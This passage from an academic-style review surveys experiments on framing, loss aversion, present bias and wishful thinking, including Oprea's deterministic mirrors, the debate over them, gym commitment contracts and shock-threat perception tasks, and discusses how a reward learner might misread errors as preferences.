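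People's own judgements about whether the two wordings should be treated alike offer some evidence. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people who contradict themselves across the wordings wish to be consistent, but they gave no figures. When Frisch asked such people in 1993, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another said that the two versions should be treated alike. McKenzie and colleagues recently showed both versions of a disease problem to the same people, of whom 71 per cent chose the sure option in the gain wording and 55 per cent in the loss wording. About a fifth showed a framing effect. Asked how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3, these people gave an average rating of 1.3 and the others 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency hardly changed either group's view. These figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants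 who passed a comprehension question, and people may defend an answer because they have just given it. Still, someone who had merely misread the numbers would probably want to change her answer on seeing the two versions together.

Framing can nevertheless make people worse off by their own standards. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky reported that people given two problems tended to take a sure gain in the first and gamble to avoid a loss in the second. Together, those choices were slightly worse than the two options they rejected, whatever the person's attitude to risk. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error, but doubt that such carefully matched pairs of problems often occur outside the laboratory.

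## Experiments on loss aversion

Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 gives up $2.50 on average. She may dislike losing money so much that refusing is right for her, or she may not have worked out what the bet is worth. An experimenter can try to distinguish these explanations by removing the risk of loss, keeping the calculation the same, and seeing whether people still refuse.

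### Refusing a certain gain

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared how people valued lotteries and riskless copies of them called deterministic mirrors. Each lottery was a set of 100 boxes holding various amounts of money, and the player received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the mirror, the player received the total of all 100 boxes divided by 100. If ten boxes held $25 and the rest held nothing, the lottery gave a 10 per cent chance of $25, while the mirror paid $2.50 for certain. The two looked almost identical on the screen. In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors.

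To measure loss aversion, Oprea put a loss of $10 in half the boxes and raised the prize in the other half, in steps of $2, until the player preferred the boxes to nothing. A second task used a loss of $15. In the lottery, a player who requires a prize of $15 to accept a possible loss of $10 behaves as if ℓ were 1.5. In the mirror, the same answer is a mistake, because the losses are only subtracted from the prizes and the player cannot lose money once the prize is above $10. For example, fifty boxes with $15 and fifty with −$10 pay exactly $2.50.

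People nevertheless demanded larger prizes in both versions. Their choices between lotteries implied an ℓ of between 1.5 and almost 2, and by Oprea's measure loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The same people tended to make the same errors with lotteries and mirrors. Oprea scored each person on how far her valuations departed from the average payoff in the directions prospect theory predicts, and the scores for the two correlated at 0.62. Three-quarters of the participants said they had used identical or mostly similar strategies for both.

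The missing 20 per cent could come from a real dislike of losses on top of the errors, or from risk making the problem harder to think about. Oprea cites a bidding experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which removing the uncertainty reduced the rate of overbidding by 20 percentage points.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to cause the errors. The results hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, a round $20 instead of $25. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and make a rough guess instead. A processing cost could explain why they guess, but not why their guesses count losses more heavily than gains.

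Oprea also ran the experiment with 113 students, who had more training and five times the pay. Their loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. This result is consistent with effort removing errors but not a preference for avoiding losses, but the design cannot separate the effect of higher pay from the effects of more training or of using students. It also does not test the prediction that larger bets should override a cautious default, because raising pay for the whole experiment is different from raising the gain and loss within one bet.

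### Noise that looks like caution

Careless answers can produce apparent loss aversion even in people who have no particular aversion to losses. Suppose a list offers prizes from $2 to $40 against a loss of $10, and a bored participant starts accepting at a random row. On average, she will start at a prize of about $20, which the experimenter will record as an ℓ of 2. If the list had stopped at $20, the same behaviour would have given an ℓ of about 1.

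Noise can also distort simple choices. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) measured how hard it is to compare two lotteries. They offered people a fixed bonus for identifying the lottery with the higher average payoff, across 2,220 problems, and used the error rates to build an index of complexity. They then applied the index to a million ordinary choices in about 11,000 problems.

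The main component of the index measures how much two options differ beyond the difference in their averages. It is calculated by ranking each option's outcomes from worst to best, averaging the gaps between the matched outcomes, and subtracting the difference in average payoff. For the $15/$10 bet against nothing, the gaps are $10 and $15, which average $12.50, and subtracting $2.50 gives a score of $10. For a certain $2.50 against nothing, the score is zero. The bet and the certain $2.50 are worth the same on average, but the bet requires a person to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. The presence of losses separately raises the index.

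As problems become more complex, choices move towards 50:50. The share of choices that went to the option with the lower average payoff was more than 33 percentage points higher in the most complex problems than in the simplest. This noise looks like risk aversion when an experimenter offers only favourable bets, because it adds refusals, and like a love of risk when all the bets are unfavourable, because it adds acceptances. Enke and Shubatt show that noise can hide or imitate a dislike of risk, though they do not deny that some people really have one.

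A Boltzmann model normally uses one rationality coefficient, β, for every problem. It therefore predicts too many mistakes in easy problems and too few in hard ones. Letting β vary with complexity improved the fit by 14 per cent, more than adding all the main features of prospect theory, including loss aversion. Even with a varying β, the model cannot predict that most people will choose the worse of two options.

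### Confusion, means and medians

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that the experiment had confused people. Before each half of the experiment, participants answered four questions about 50 boxes holding $16 and 50 holding nothing. They had to say, for example, how likely they were to receive $8, which is impossible in the lottery and certain in the mirror. Simonsohn reported on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error. Among the rest, the median valuation of mirrors was at or very close to the correct value, while the median valuations of lotteries largely followed prospect theory.

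The critics found other signs of confusion. About 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Among those who made no errors on the training questions, 12.4 per cent still gave incoherent answers. In a July 2025 revision, announced in Wu (2025), *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics argued that noisy answers could create both the loss aversion and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors. Someone who answers carelessly throughout will make large errors on both lotteries and mirrors.

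Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depended on using medians. Among people who had made no training errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in both loss-aversion tasks and in all eight other tasks that Oprea analysed (p < 0.001 for each). About 75 per cent of the errors in valuing mirrors were in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Mirror valuations also remained correlated with lottery valuations.

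Both sides can be right about the numbers because medians and means measure different things. If six people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50 and four value it at $7.50, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4.50. The median describes the typical person, who got it right, and the mean shows that the mistakes did not cancel out. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the medians because they hardly changed when he resampled the data, but came to prefer a third measure, the share of people who show each pattern. He also noticed that the list for the $10 loss offered no answer equal to the correct value, so someone who calculated perfectly would still have appeared to make a small error in one of the two tasks that measure loss aversion.

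The training questions are harder to interpret. Oprea designed them to teach, so participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Only 12 per cent of all errors were both on the last question and consistent with mistaking a mirror for a lottery. People who made more training errors also showed more of the prospect-theory pattern in lotteries, which a general lack of effort might explain but mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not.

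Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues tested these arguments on new participants in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026). In one experiment, 1,200 people saw bags of tickets in a format close to Oprea's. They chose between a stated sum and a bag that paid $30 with some probability. In the riskless version, the bag instead paid that probability times $30 for certain. The stated sum was equally likely to be a dollar more or a dollar less than the bag's average value, so someone who cared only about average earnings would take it half the time. The table shows how often people took the stated sum in the half of the experiment they did first.

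| Group | Real risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 78% | 60% |
| Reminder that the task has no risk | 76% | 53% |
| No errors on the questions beforehand | 81% | 49% |
| At least one error | 75% | 58% |

The reminder, which appeared only in the riskless tasks, removed most of the excess there, while people's caution about real risk hardly changed. Those who had understood the questions were slightly more cautious about real risk than the others. This is the opposite of what Oprea had found and of what one would expect if the caution came from low effort. In a separate experiment, errors on the training questions predicted later misunderstandings even though participants had received corrections.

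None of these tasks involved a loss, so Bernheim and colleagues' results bear on loss aversion only by analogy. Oprea's data are still the direct evidence. They support the claim that some people demand extra compensation for losses that cannot happen, so estimates of ℓ from such lists include errors. They do not establish that errors cause most of the loss aversion in earlier experiments, because typical participants who made no training errors valued the mirrors correctly and still demanded extra compensation in the lotteries. The errors lean in one direction, but this does not show that people find losses especially difficult, since random answers on a lopsided list would lean the same way.

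### Whether an error can be a preference

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can show the prospect-theory pattern without risk, but rejects what Oprea infers from it. Kahneman and Tversky never described the pattern as rational, and they derived it from principles of perception that apply to brightness and temperature as well as money. Wakker therefore argues that finding it in riskless mirrors supports their theory. He regards complexity as one explanation of loss aversion, not a replacement for it.

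Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for what matters to a person's welfare, whereas economists often use it for whatever the person chooses. A mistaken refusal expresses a preference only in the second sense. In a short *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that the original paper did not reject prospect theory, and that its evidence concerns what the theory describes.

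A reward learner needs something like ℓ to predict refusals, whatever their cause, but an assistant acting for people should leave out any part of ℓ that is a mistake. Wakker cites earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto that did roughly this, estimating the distortions in people's choices and removing them to recover their underlying values. The method works only if the analyst already knows which part of the behaviour is distortion.

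### People who accept losing bets

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found that people with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse, the opposite of what we would expect if loss aversion came from the effort of thinking. The study surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and measured their cognitive ability with nine questions, including shape puzzles and three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The result held after controlling for income and education. People with higher scores were less averse to risk when a bet involved only gains.

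The survey estimated each person's ℓ from 20 choices. After each answer, a program picked the next question to reveal as much as possible about their attitudes to risk and loss. This method separates loss aversion from a general dislike of risk, which a single bet cannot do.

One of the bets offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Someone who was otherwise neutral about risk would take it only if

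½·10 − ½·ℓ·12 > 0

which requires ℓ to be below 0.83. Chapman and colleagues call anyone with an ℓ below 1 loss tolerant. In the representative sample, 60 per cent took the bet, compared with 28 per cent of a group of students. Economists who forecast the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected only 30 per cent of the general public to accept.

Someone calculating carefully would also refuse this bet, so the students' answers to it do not prove that they were loss averse. The estimates from all 20 questions are better evidence, because they show that people with high scores missed the best average payoff by giving losses too much weight, and people with low scores by giving them too little. A lower processing cost should have brought the high scorers closer to an ℓ of 1.

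Processing costs might make people with low scores answer more randomly, but random answers would only raise acceptance of a losing bet towards 50 per cent, not to 60. A default policy of gambling could raise it to 60 per cent, but only 39 per cent of the same sample chose an even chance of $15 over a certain $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. To fit both results, the default would have to favour bets that could lose money and oppose bets that could not, which would only restate the result.

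The estimates of ℓ were also fairly stable. In an earlier survey of 2,000 adults, measurements taken about six months apart had a correlation of 0.38, close to the 0.41 for risk aversion. Of those who were loss tolerant the first time, 71 per cent were loss tolerant again. Loss-tolerant people also reported more gambling, put more of their assets in shares and had suffered more financial shocks. These patterns would be unlikely if the answers were pure noise.

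The evidence that loss aversion rises with cognitive ability is weaker than the evidence that loss tolerance exists. Chapman and colleagues mention another large American study that found the same link, but also a large Danish study that found none. In Oprea's experiment, people who did badly on cognitive reflection questions showed more of the prospect-theory pattern, but the measure of that pattern combined loss aversion with errors about probabilities. These studies therefore don't establish that loss aversion always rises with ability, but the American results are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is mainly a failure to calculate.

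Loss tolerance causes a different problem for anyone who wants to use a single value of ℓ. In three measurements, Chapman and colleagues classed 57, 47 and 55 per cent of the general public as loss tolerant, compared with 32, 22 and 16 per cent of students. A recent meta-analysis of more than 150 studies put the mean ℓ at 1.96. At that value, the $10/$12 bet is worth −$6.76, so a model would predict that people firmly refuse a bet that most of them accept.

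Earlier research may have missed loss-tolerant people because it relied heavily on students and because some experiments could not reveal loss tolerance. One well-known survey of the Dutch population offered 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. A reward learner trained on such choices could not detect an ℓ well below 1. Even if it could, it would not necessarily be right to gamble on these people's behalf, since they had fewer financial assets and might not want it to.

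### The gap between buying and selling prices

People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Economists have long cited this gap, too, as evidence of loss aversion, on the view that people treat giving up the object as a loss. But someone unsure what an object is worth might also offer little and ask a lot to avoid a bad deal.

Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*. They asked 92 students in Poland about lottery tickets that paid, for example, 600 or 100 złoty depending on the colour of a ball. At each price, the students could say they would certainly buy, would certainly not buy, or were unsure. They answered the same questions about issuing a ticket, which meant taking the price now and paying the prize later. The students also gave selling prices for a ticket they imagined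 owning, but the researchers measured the gap using issuing prices, which do not depend on owning a ticket first.

Suppose a student would certainly buy at 250 złoty or less and certainly not at 300 or more. She would certainly issue a ticket for 450 or more and certainly not for 390 or less. The gap between her buying and issuing prices is 200 złoty, which divides as follows:

200 = (300 − 250) + (390 − 300) + (450 − 390)

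The first and last terms, 50 and 60, are the ranges in which she is unsure. In the middle range of 90 złoty, she is certain that she wants neither to buy nor to issue, and Lewandowski and colleagues attribute this part to loss aversion. Imprecision then accounts for the other 110 of the 200 złoty. It accounts for 50 if the researchers count only her doubts about buying, or 60 if they count only her doubts about issuing. The method therefore gives a range for each explanation instead of a single share.

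The students fell into four groups. For some, the gap came entirely from the part they were certain about, for others it came entirely from being unsure, and for a third group it came from both. In the fourth group, the part they were certain about was negative, meaning that at some prices they would rule out neither buying nor issuing. Like the surveys of loss tolerance, these differences make a single ℓ for everybody look doubtful.

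The study was small, with 170 usable sets of answers, and participants were unpaid. It did not vary how long people had to think or how much they stood to gain, so it can't show whether the "not sure" range would shrink with effort. The range might shrink, as it would if it came from an information cost, or it might remain because the person has no exact price in mind. The loss-aversion measure is the part of the gap left after subtracting imprecision, so people with larger gaps scored higher on it partly by construction.

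Other data suggest a smaller role for loss aversion. Most people in Chapman and colleagues' surveys asked more to give something up than they would pay for it, but the size of this gap did not correlate with any of the surveys' measures of loss aversion in bets. So a learner that sees someone ask $20 for a mug she would not have bought for $10 cannot safely conclude that she would turn down a favourable bet.

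## Experiments on present bias

Economists call two different findings "present bias". In one, people comparing sums of money in a single sitting seem to discount short delays very steeply and long delays much less. In the other, people make a plan and reverse it when it is time to act. O'Donoghue and Rabin's formula produces both when b is below 1, so researchers have often estimated b from the first finding and taken it as a measure of the second, even though a person can show the first without ever changing a plan.

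Suppose each month of delay takes 4 per cent off the value of a payment to someone. She finds it hard to work out what a delayed $100 is worth, so she gives the right answer a weight of 0.8 and a middling guess of $50 a weight of 0.2:

perceived value = 0.8 × 100 × 0.96^t + 0.2 × 50

where t is the delay in months. She values $100 at $86.80 if it comes in one month, $59 if it comes in a year and $12.60 if it comes in seven years. An economist would infer annual discount rates of 82, 41 and 26 per cent, when her own rate is 39 per cent throughout. Yet she never reverses a plan, because her rule depends only on the length of the wait. A choice between payments six and seven months away looks the same to her six months later, when the first is due at once. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, derive a rule of this form for a Bayesian who gets only a noisy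 signal of her best choice and combines it with a prior. The first finding could therefore come from a limit on processing.

### Discounting without a delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay, much as Oprea had removed the risk from lotteries. In the ordinary task, a participant said how much money today she would value as much as, for example, $50 in 12 months. In the other task, an "atemporal mirror", she valued an immediate payment of $50 after it had been reduced by 4 per cent 12 times. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31, whatever her attitude to waiting.

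Five hundred people did both the delay task and the mirrors, in which payments shrank over repeated rounds with no waiting. In the mirrors, they undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. The implied annual discount rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 extra rounds of shrinking and by 5.6 points for every extra year of delay, so the pattern was 86 per cent as strong without waiting. A person's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34. The delayed payments were hypothetical, whereas participants had a chance of real money from the mirrors, which should have made their answers in the mirrors more accurate.

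When Enke and colleagues fitted the usual formula to the mirrors, they got a b of 0.85, which most economists would interpret as clear present bias. The fitted monthly discount factor was 0.96, exactly the rate of shrinkage in the task, so nearly all the error was in b.

The pattern was also stronger when people seemed unsure. In a further experiment, 645 people made hypothetical choices with delays of up to seven years and said how certain they were of each valuation. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and gave a different answer to 60 per cent of repeated questions. Between delays of about one month and seven years, the implied discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions and by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. When people were both certain and consistent, the decline was only a tenth as strong as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues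 conclude that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. That figure assumes that confident people differ from doubtful ones only in making fewer errors, which the experiment could not test. The decline was also linked to doubt and inconsistency among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year.

Making the problem harder strengthened the pattern. Another 302 people saw either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic expressions, with $40 written as (4·8/2) + (8·9/2) − 12, and had 25 seconds to answer. They were less certain and less consistent than the earlier participants, and their implied discount rates fell more steeply with delay. Everyone in this group faced both the arithmetic and the time limit, so either could be responsible. None of these experiments raised the reward for accuracy, so they show that processing limits matter but not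 whether people would overcome them for a larger reward.

### Moving both dates

An experimenter can distinguish present bias from misjudgment of the wait's length by delaying both payments equally. She asks participants to choose between a payment today and one in six months, and then between a payment in six months and one in twelve. The wait is six months in both choices, so a participant who misjudges its length should misjudge it equally in both. If the participant is more patient when neither payment is immediate, he is giving extra weight to the present. Economists call this a front-end delay effect.

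Enke and colleagues found a small present-bias effect. Moving both dates later lowered the implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for hypothetical money and for vouchers. In the mirrors the effect went the other way, so arithmetic mistakes cannot explain it. The effect was also unrelated to people's uncertainty, and the added sums did not increase it. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend measuring present bias by moving both dates rather than estimating b from the shape of the discounting curve.

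Enke and Graeber had reached a similar conclusion by fitting a model that included both explanations. Allowing for people's uncertainty improved the fit twice as much as adding present bias, but the model could not explain the data without present bias. They also told participants that economists in a poll had recommended the most patient choice. Uncertain people were twice as likely as the others to revise their answers toward patience, which suggests that many of them saw their impatience as a possible mistake.

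To observe a reversal, an experimenter has to question the same person again at a later date. Even a front-end delay effect does not show one, because the person answers both questions on the same day.

### Plans about work and plans about money

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) tested for present bias in how students at Berkeley scheduled work over seven weeks. The work was tedious and consisted of transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In the first week, students divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates. In the second week, they divided the same work again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one of their choices at random, and they had to carry it out. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected when people worked but not what they earned.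 Students also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week, whatever they chose, so postponing work did not save them the trouble of logging on.

The 80 students in the main analysis at first assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When that date arrived they assigned it 24.1, or 9 per cent fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimated b at 0.89. In their model, the effort cost of doing e tasks rises with (e + 10)^1.59, where the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks. If tasks trade one for one and ordinary discounting over a week is negligible, a student choosing on the day sets

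[(e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10)]^0.59 = b

where e₁ is today's work and e₂ is next week's. Someone with 50 tasks would plan to do 25 on each date, then do only 21 or 22 on the first and leave 28 or 29 for the second.

Students were much less inconsistent over money than over work. Seventy-five of them also divided $20 between earlier and later payments, and received any immediate payment in cash in the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues estimated b for money at 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays they included. A student's b for money was uncorrelated with her b for work, so a learner that measured one could not use it to predict the other.

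Several explanations based on limits in processing information do not fit the results for work well. The problem was equally complicated in both weeks, and random error would not consistently move work from today to next week. Few students were short of time, since they typically chose about eight hours before the deadline. They had also practised before making their first plan, although some may still have found the work harder than expected.

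Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found the same contrast in a three-day online experiment. They estimated b at 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. Participants also predicted their own later choices, and these predictions implied a b of 0.80 to 0.88 for work, so people foresaw some but not all of their bias.

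The contrast may not hold everywhere. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high school students in China. One possible reason is that students with little cash may spend a payment on the day they get it, so money today is closer to consumption today for them than for people with savings.

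### When the choice is certain to count

In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day of work had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether this low chance matters. Online workers divided 360 rows of counting between two consecutive Wednesdays. They made their choices on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. For some workers, each choice had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. For others, the experimenter fixed the exchange rate in advance, announced before the second choice which day's choices would take effect, or did both.

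| Chance that the choice made on the day counts | Estimated b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

Under the fitted model, a worker who plans on Monday to do about 125 rows that Wednesday would do about 105 if her choice had a one-in-ten chance of counting, and almost none if it were certain to count. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 180 people finished the experiment, and the two lowest estimates rely on a single exchange rate and on a cost of effort taken from the first group. Even so, a value of b as high as 0.7 would be hard to reconcile with the result for choices that were certain to count.

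Raising the chance that a choice counts from 10 to 100 per cent multiplies the expected stakes by ten. If people postponed work to avoid thinking hard, they should have postponed less when the stakes rose. An information cost can still contribute to the result by masking present bias at low stakes. If thinking carefully is not worthwhile for a choice that will probably never take effect, a worker might stay near her default, such as an even split, on both days. With more at stake, she would think harder about what she wants, which on Wednesday is to put the work off.

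Reddinger favours another explanation, that people give special weight to certain outcomes. Anything in the future might fail to happen, so only an immediate outcome can be fully certain, and adding risk to it reduces its appeal. An earlier experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Reddinger describes, fits this account. When people were asked to imagine choosing between $50 now and $55 in four weeks, 82 per cent took the $50 if both payments were certain, but only 39 per cent did if each had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. In Reddinger's own data, however, b was almost as low at a 50 per cent chance as at certainty. That result fits the explanation based on higher stakes at least as well as the one based on certainty, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which is right.

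### Paying to be bound

Many economists have treated demand for commitment as decisive evidence of present bias, because a person who freely chooses her information would pay nothing to remove an option.

In the fourth week at Berkeley, students could choose whether their early plan or their later revision would have a 90 per cent chance of counting. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 chose the early plan, which is not far from what coin tosses would produce. Hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents to commit to the early plan or to keep the flexibility. The students who chose commitment had a b of 0.84 in the earlier weeks, compared with 0.97 for the rest, and the commitment would have made them do more work than they wanted to on the day. This link is better evidence than the number who chose commitment, because random choice would not produce it.

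Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, tested demand for commitment among 1,292 gym members. Each chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer could never pay more than the first, but 64 per cent of members took it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The researchers then reversed the condition, offering $80 only to those who went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 28 and 34 per cent took those offers, including many who expected to go more often than the limit allowed.

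Members who accepted a contract to exercise more were also more likely to accept one to exercise less. Present bias cannot explain this, since few people need help with both. Noise can explain it, because someone who misjudges the value of a contract will sometimes accept a bad one, and people who misjudge more will accept more of both kinds. Some members may also have agreed to whatever the researchers offered, and the experiment does not separate this from noise.

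The contracts may have been poor value even for members with present bias. Suppose a visit brings a member $8 of later benefit, and the effort of going on a given day is equally likely to be equivalent to any amount from $0 to $10. Beforehand, she wants to go whenever the effort is below $8. With b at 0.8, she will go only when it is below $6.40. A contract that forced her to go every day would gain her an average of 80 cents on the 16 per cent of days when the effort is between $6.40 and $8, or about 13 cents a day overall. It would lose her an average of $1 on the 20 per cent of days when the effort is above $8, or 20 cents a day overall. She is better off without the contract, and a money penalty that she sometimes has to pay would not help her either.

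People who know their own weakness should often refuse commitment contracts, because they may fail and lose the penalty. Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. Demand for contracts to exercise more was 7 percentage points lower as a result. The final version of the study, *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), reports little association between taking a contract and measured time inconsistency, whereas the Berkeley experiment found one. The Berkeley students' choices may have been more informative because they were committing to a division of work one week ahead and had no penalty to lose. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment, savers chose their own penalties for missing deposits, and 55 per cent defaulted and lost money.

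The gym members may still have been present-biased, even though their demand for commitment was noisy. Carrera and colleagues also asked how much members would pay for a reward of a set amount per visit. A member who expects to go ten times, and has no wish to change her behaviour, should value an extra dollar per visit at about $10. Members valued the extra dollar at $0.55 to $1.40 more than they expected to earn from it, as though they were also paying for the motivation to go. Errors in these valuations can go in either direction and so tend to cancel out, whereas errors about a contract that is worthless to someone can only add to take-up. The valuations imply that members believed their b to be between 0.74 and 0.93. The information that reduced demand for contracts increased what members would pay to change their behaviour.

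### Too little time, again

People can also reverse plans because they expected to have more time. A student who plans an evening of work every Monday and forgets that something always comes up will postpone the work each week, even if she gives no extra weight to the present. To separate this cause from present bias, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, had participants divide tasks between that evening and a day later in the week, and let them revise the division in the evening. A week later, some participants saw how much work they had postponed and how far they had missed their predicted bedtimes. Those who had been too optimistic about their time should then plan less work for the evening and so postpone less, while those who had underestimated their present bias should keep the same plan but want commitment more.

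Among people who had postponed work in the first week, seeing the record reduced postponement and increased demand for commitment. Breig and colleagues compared each of them with a similar person who had not seen such a record, and classified 39 per cent as too optimistic, 25 per cent as present-biased, 21 per cent as both and 15 per cent as neither. These shares are rough, because random differences within the pairs would also spread people across all four groups. But the fall in postponement is good evidence that present bias does not cause every reversal. Some of the Berkeley students may have had busier weeks than they expected, though optimism explains less well why the students who had revised their plans most were the ones who wanted commitment.

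An information-cost model can include an optimistic prior about free time, but it does not explain why the prior is optimistic or why it survives years of late bedtimes that take no effort to notice. It also does not explain the small front-end delay effect or the larger tendency to put off work, which grew when the choice mattered more. It can explain some of the demand for commitment, and it best explains why discount rates fall with delay, since most of that decline seems to come from the difficulty of valuing distant money. A reward learner that estimated its present-bias parameter, b, from a list of delayed payments could therefore find present bias in someone who keeps all her plans, and then restrict her choices to prevent a reversal she would never make.

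## Experiments on motivated reasoning

In an information-cost model, a threat should not affect how accurately a person answers a question if her answer cannot change the threat. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people and found that such threats do change people's answers.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds of answering, and if it tilted the other way they were safe. Their answers could not change the risk of a shock, and they earned money for accuracy. The dangerous direction varied, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the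 comparison. The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Task | Threat | People | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 |
| Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
| Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 407 | 8.5 |

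Across the four experiments, people were right about 78.1 per cent of the safe patterns and 69.8 per cent of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues call this wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning in which people believe a feared outcome is less likely than it is.

Accuracy was lower on dangerous patterns than on safe ones, and in all four experiments this gap was larger when the patterns were hard. In the shock experiment it was about 2.5 points for the two easier levels and 8 points for the hardest. If fear had simply made people careless, the gap should have been largest on easy patterns, where they could be surest of the danger. When participants had nothing to lose, their accuracy fell between their accuracy on safe and on dangerous patterns, so the threat mostly biased their answers towards "safe" instead of adding random mistakes. The gap also did not depend on people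 thinking that a safe answer could prevent a loss. When asked afterwards, 81 per cent knew that their answers had no effect on the losses, and the gap was about as large for them as for the rest.

Participants in the shock experiment also reported how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. On average, they assigned a 48.6 per cent probability to having seen the dangerous pattern, although it appeared half the time. The difference is small but statistically significant. It violates the rule that beliefs after looking must average to the prior, so no information cost can explain it unless participants had the wrong prior.

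### Pay and the clarity of the evidence

Engelmann and colleagues first modelled wishful thinking as a trade-off between comfort now and money later. In their model, the gap in belief between safe and dangerous patterns is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2c)

where q is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings the shock or loss, Z is how bad that would be, σ is how much the person minds waiting for it, M is the prize for accuracy, and c is the difficulty of deceiving oneself, which rises with the clarity of the evidence. A larger prize should narrow the gap, and a worse threat should widen it in proportion.

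In the first three experiments, the high prize was between 20 and 200 times the low one. People took longer to answer for the high prize and said they concentrated harder, but neither their accuracy nor the gap changed significantly. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made them more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. A very large c could explain why the prize made no difference, but the size of the loss should still have mattered, unless losing £5 felt hardly worse than losing 10p. With £8 at stake, people were right about 60.3 per cent of dangerous patterns, compared with 71.2 per cent of patterns when they had nothing to lose. This wishful thinking cost them 87p on average, about ten minutes' pay on the platform that recruited them.

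The dot task gave people up to 40 seconds, long enough to improve their answers by counting. Here the high prize raised accuracy by 1.6 points. It did not significantly narrow the gap for the group as a whole, but it did among the 154 people who said they sometimes counted, and not among the 214 who never counted. The 36 who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time, which left little room for wishful thinking. People chose whether to count, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the gap itself.

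In these experiments, pay reduced wishful thinking only in the way an information-cost model describes, by leading some people to get clearer evidence, which left less room for self-deception. A capacity model correctly predicts that pay will not improve accuracy when the patch disappears after 150 milliseconds, but it does not explain why the errors favour the safe answer. An analyst who had seen only the dot task might conclude that people made every error to avoid the effort of counting, and wrongly expect a large enough prize to remove errors in the other tasks too. Engelmann and colleagues' revised model assumes that self-deception is free up to a limit set by the ambiguity of the evidence, and impossible beyond it. In the model, people therefore deceive themselves up to that limit whatever the prize or the threat.

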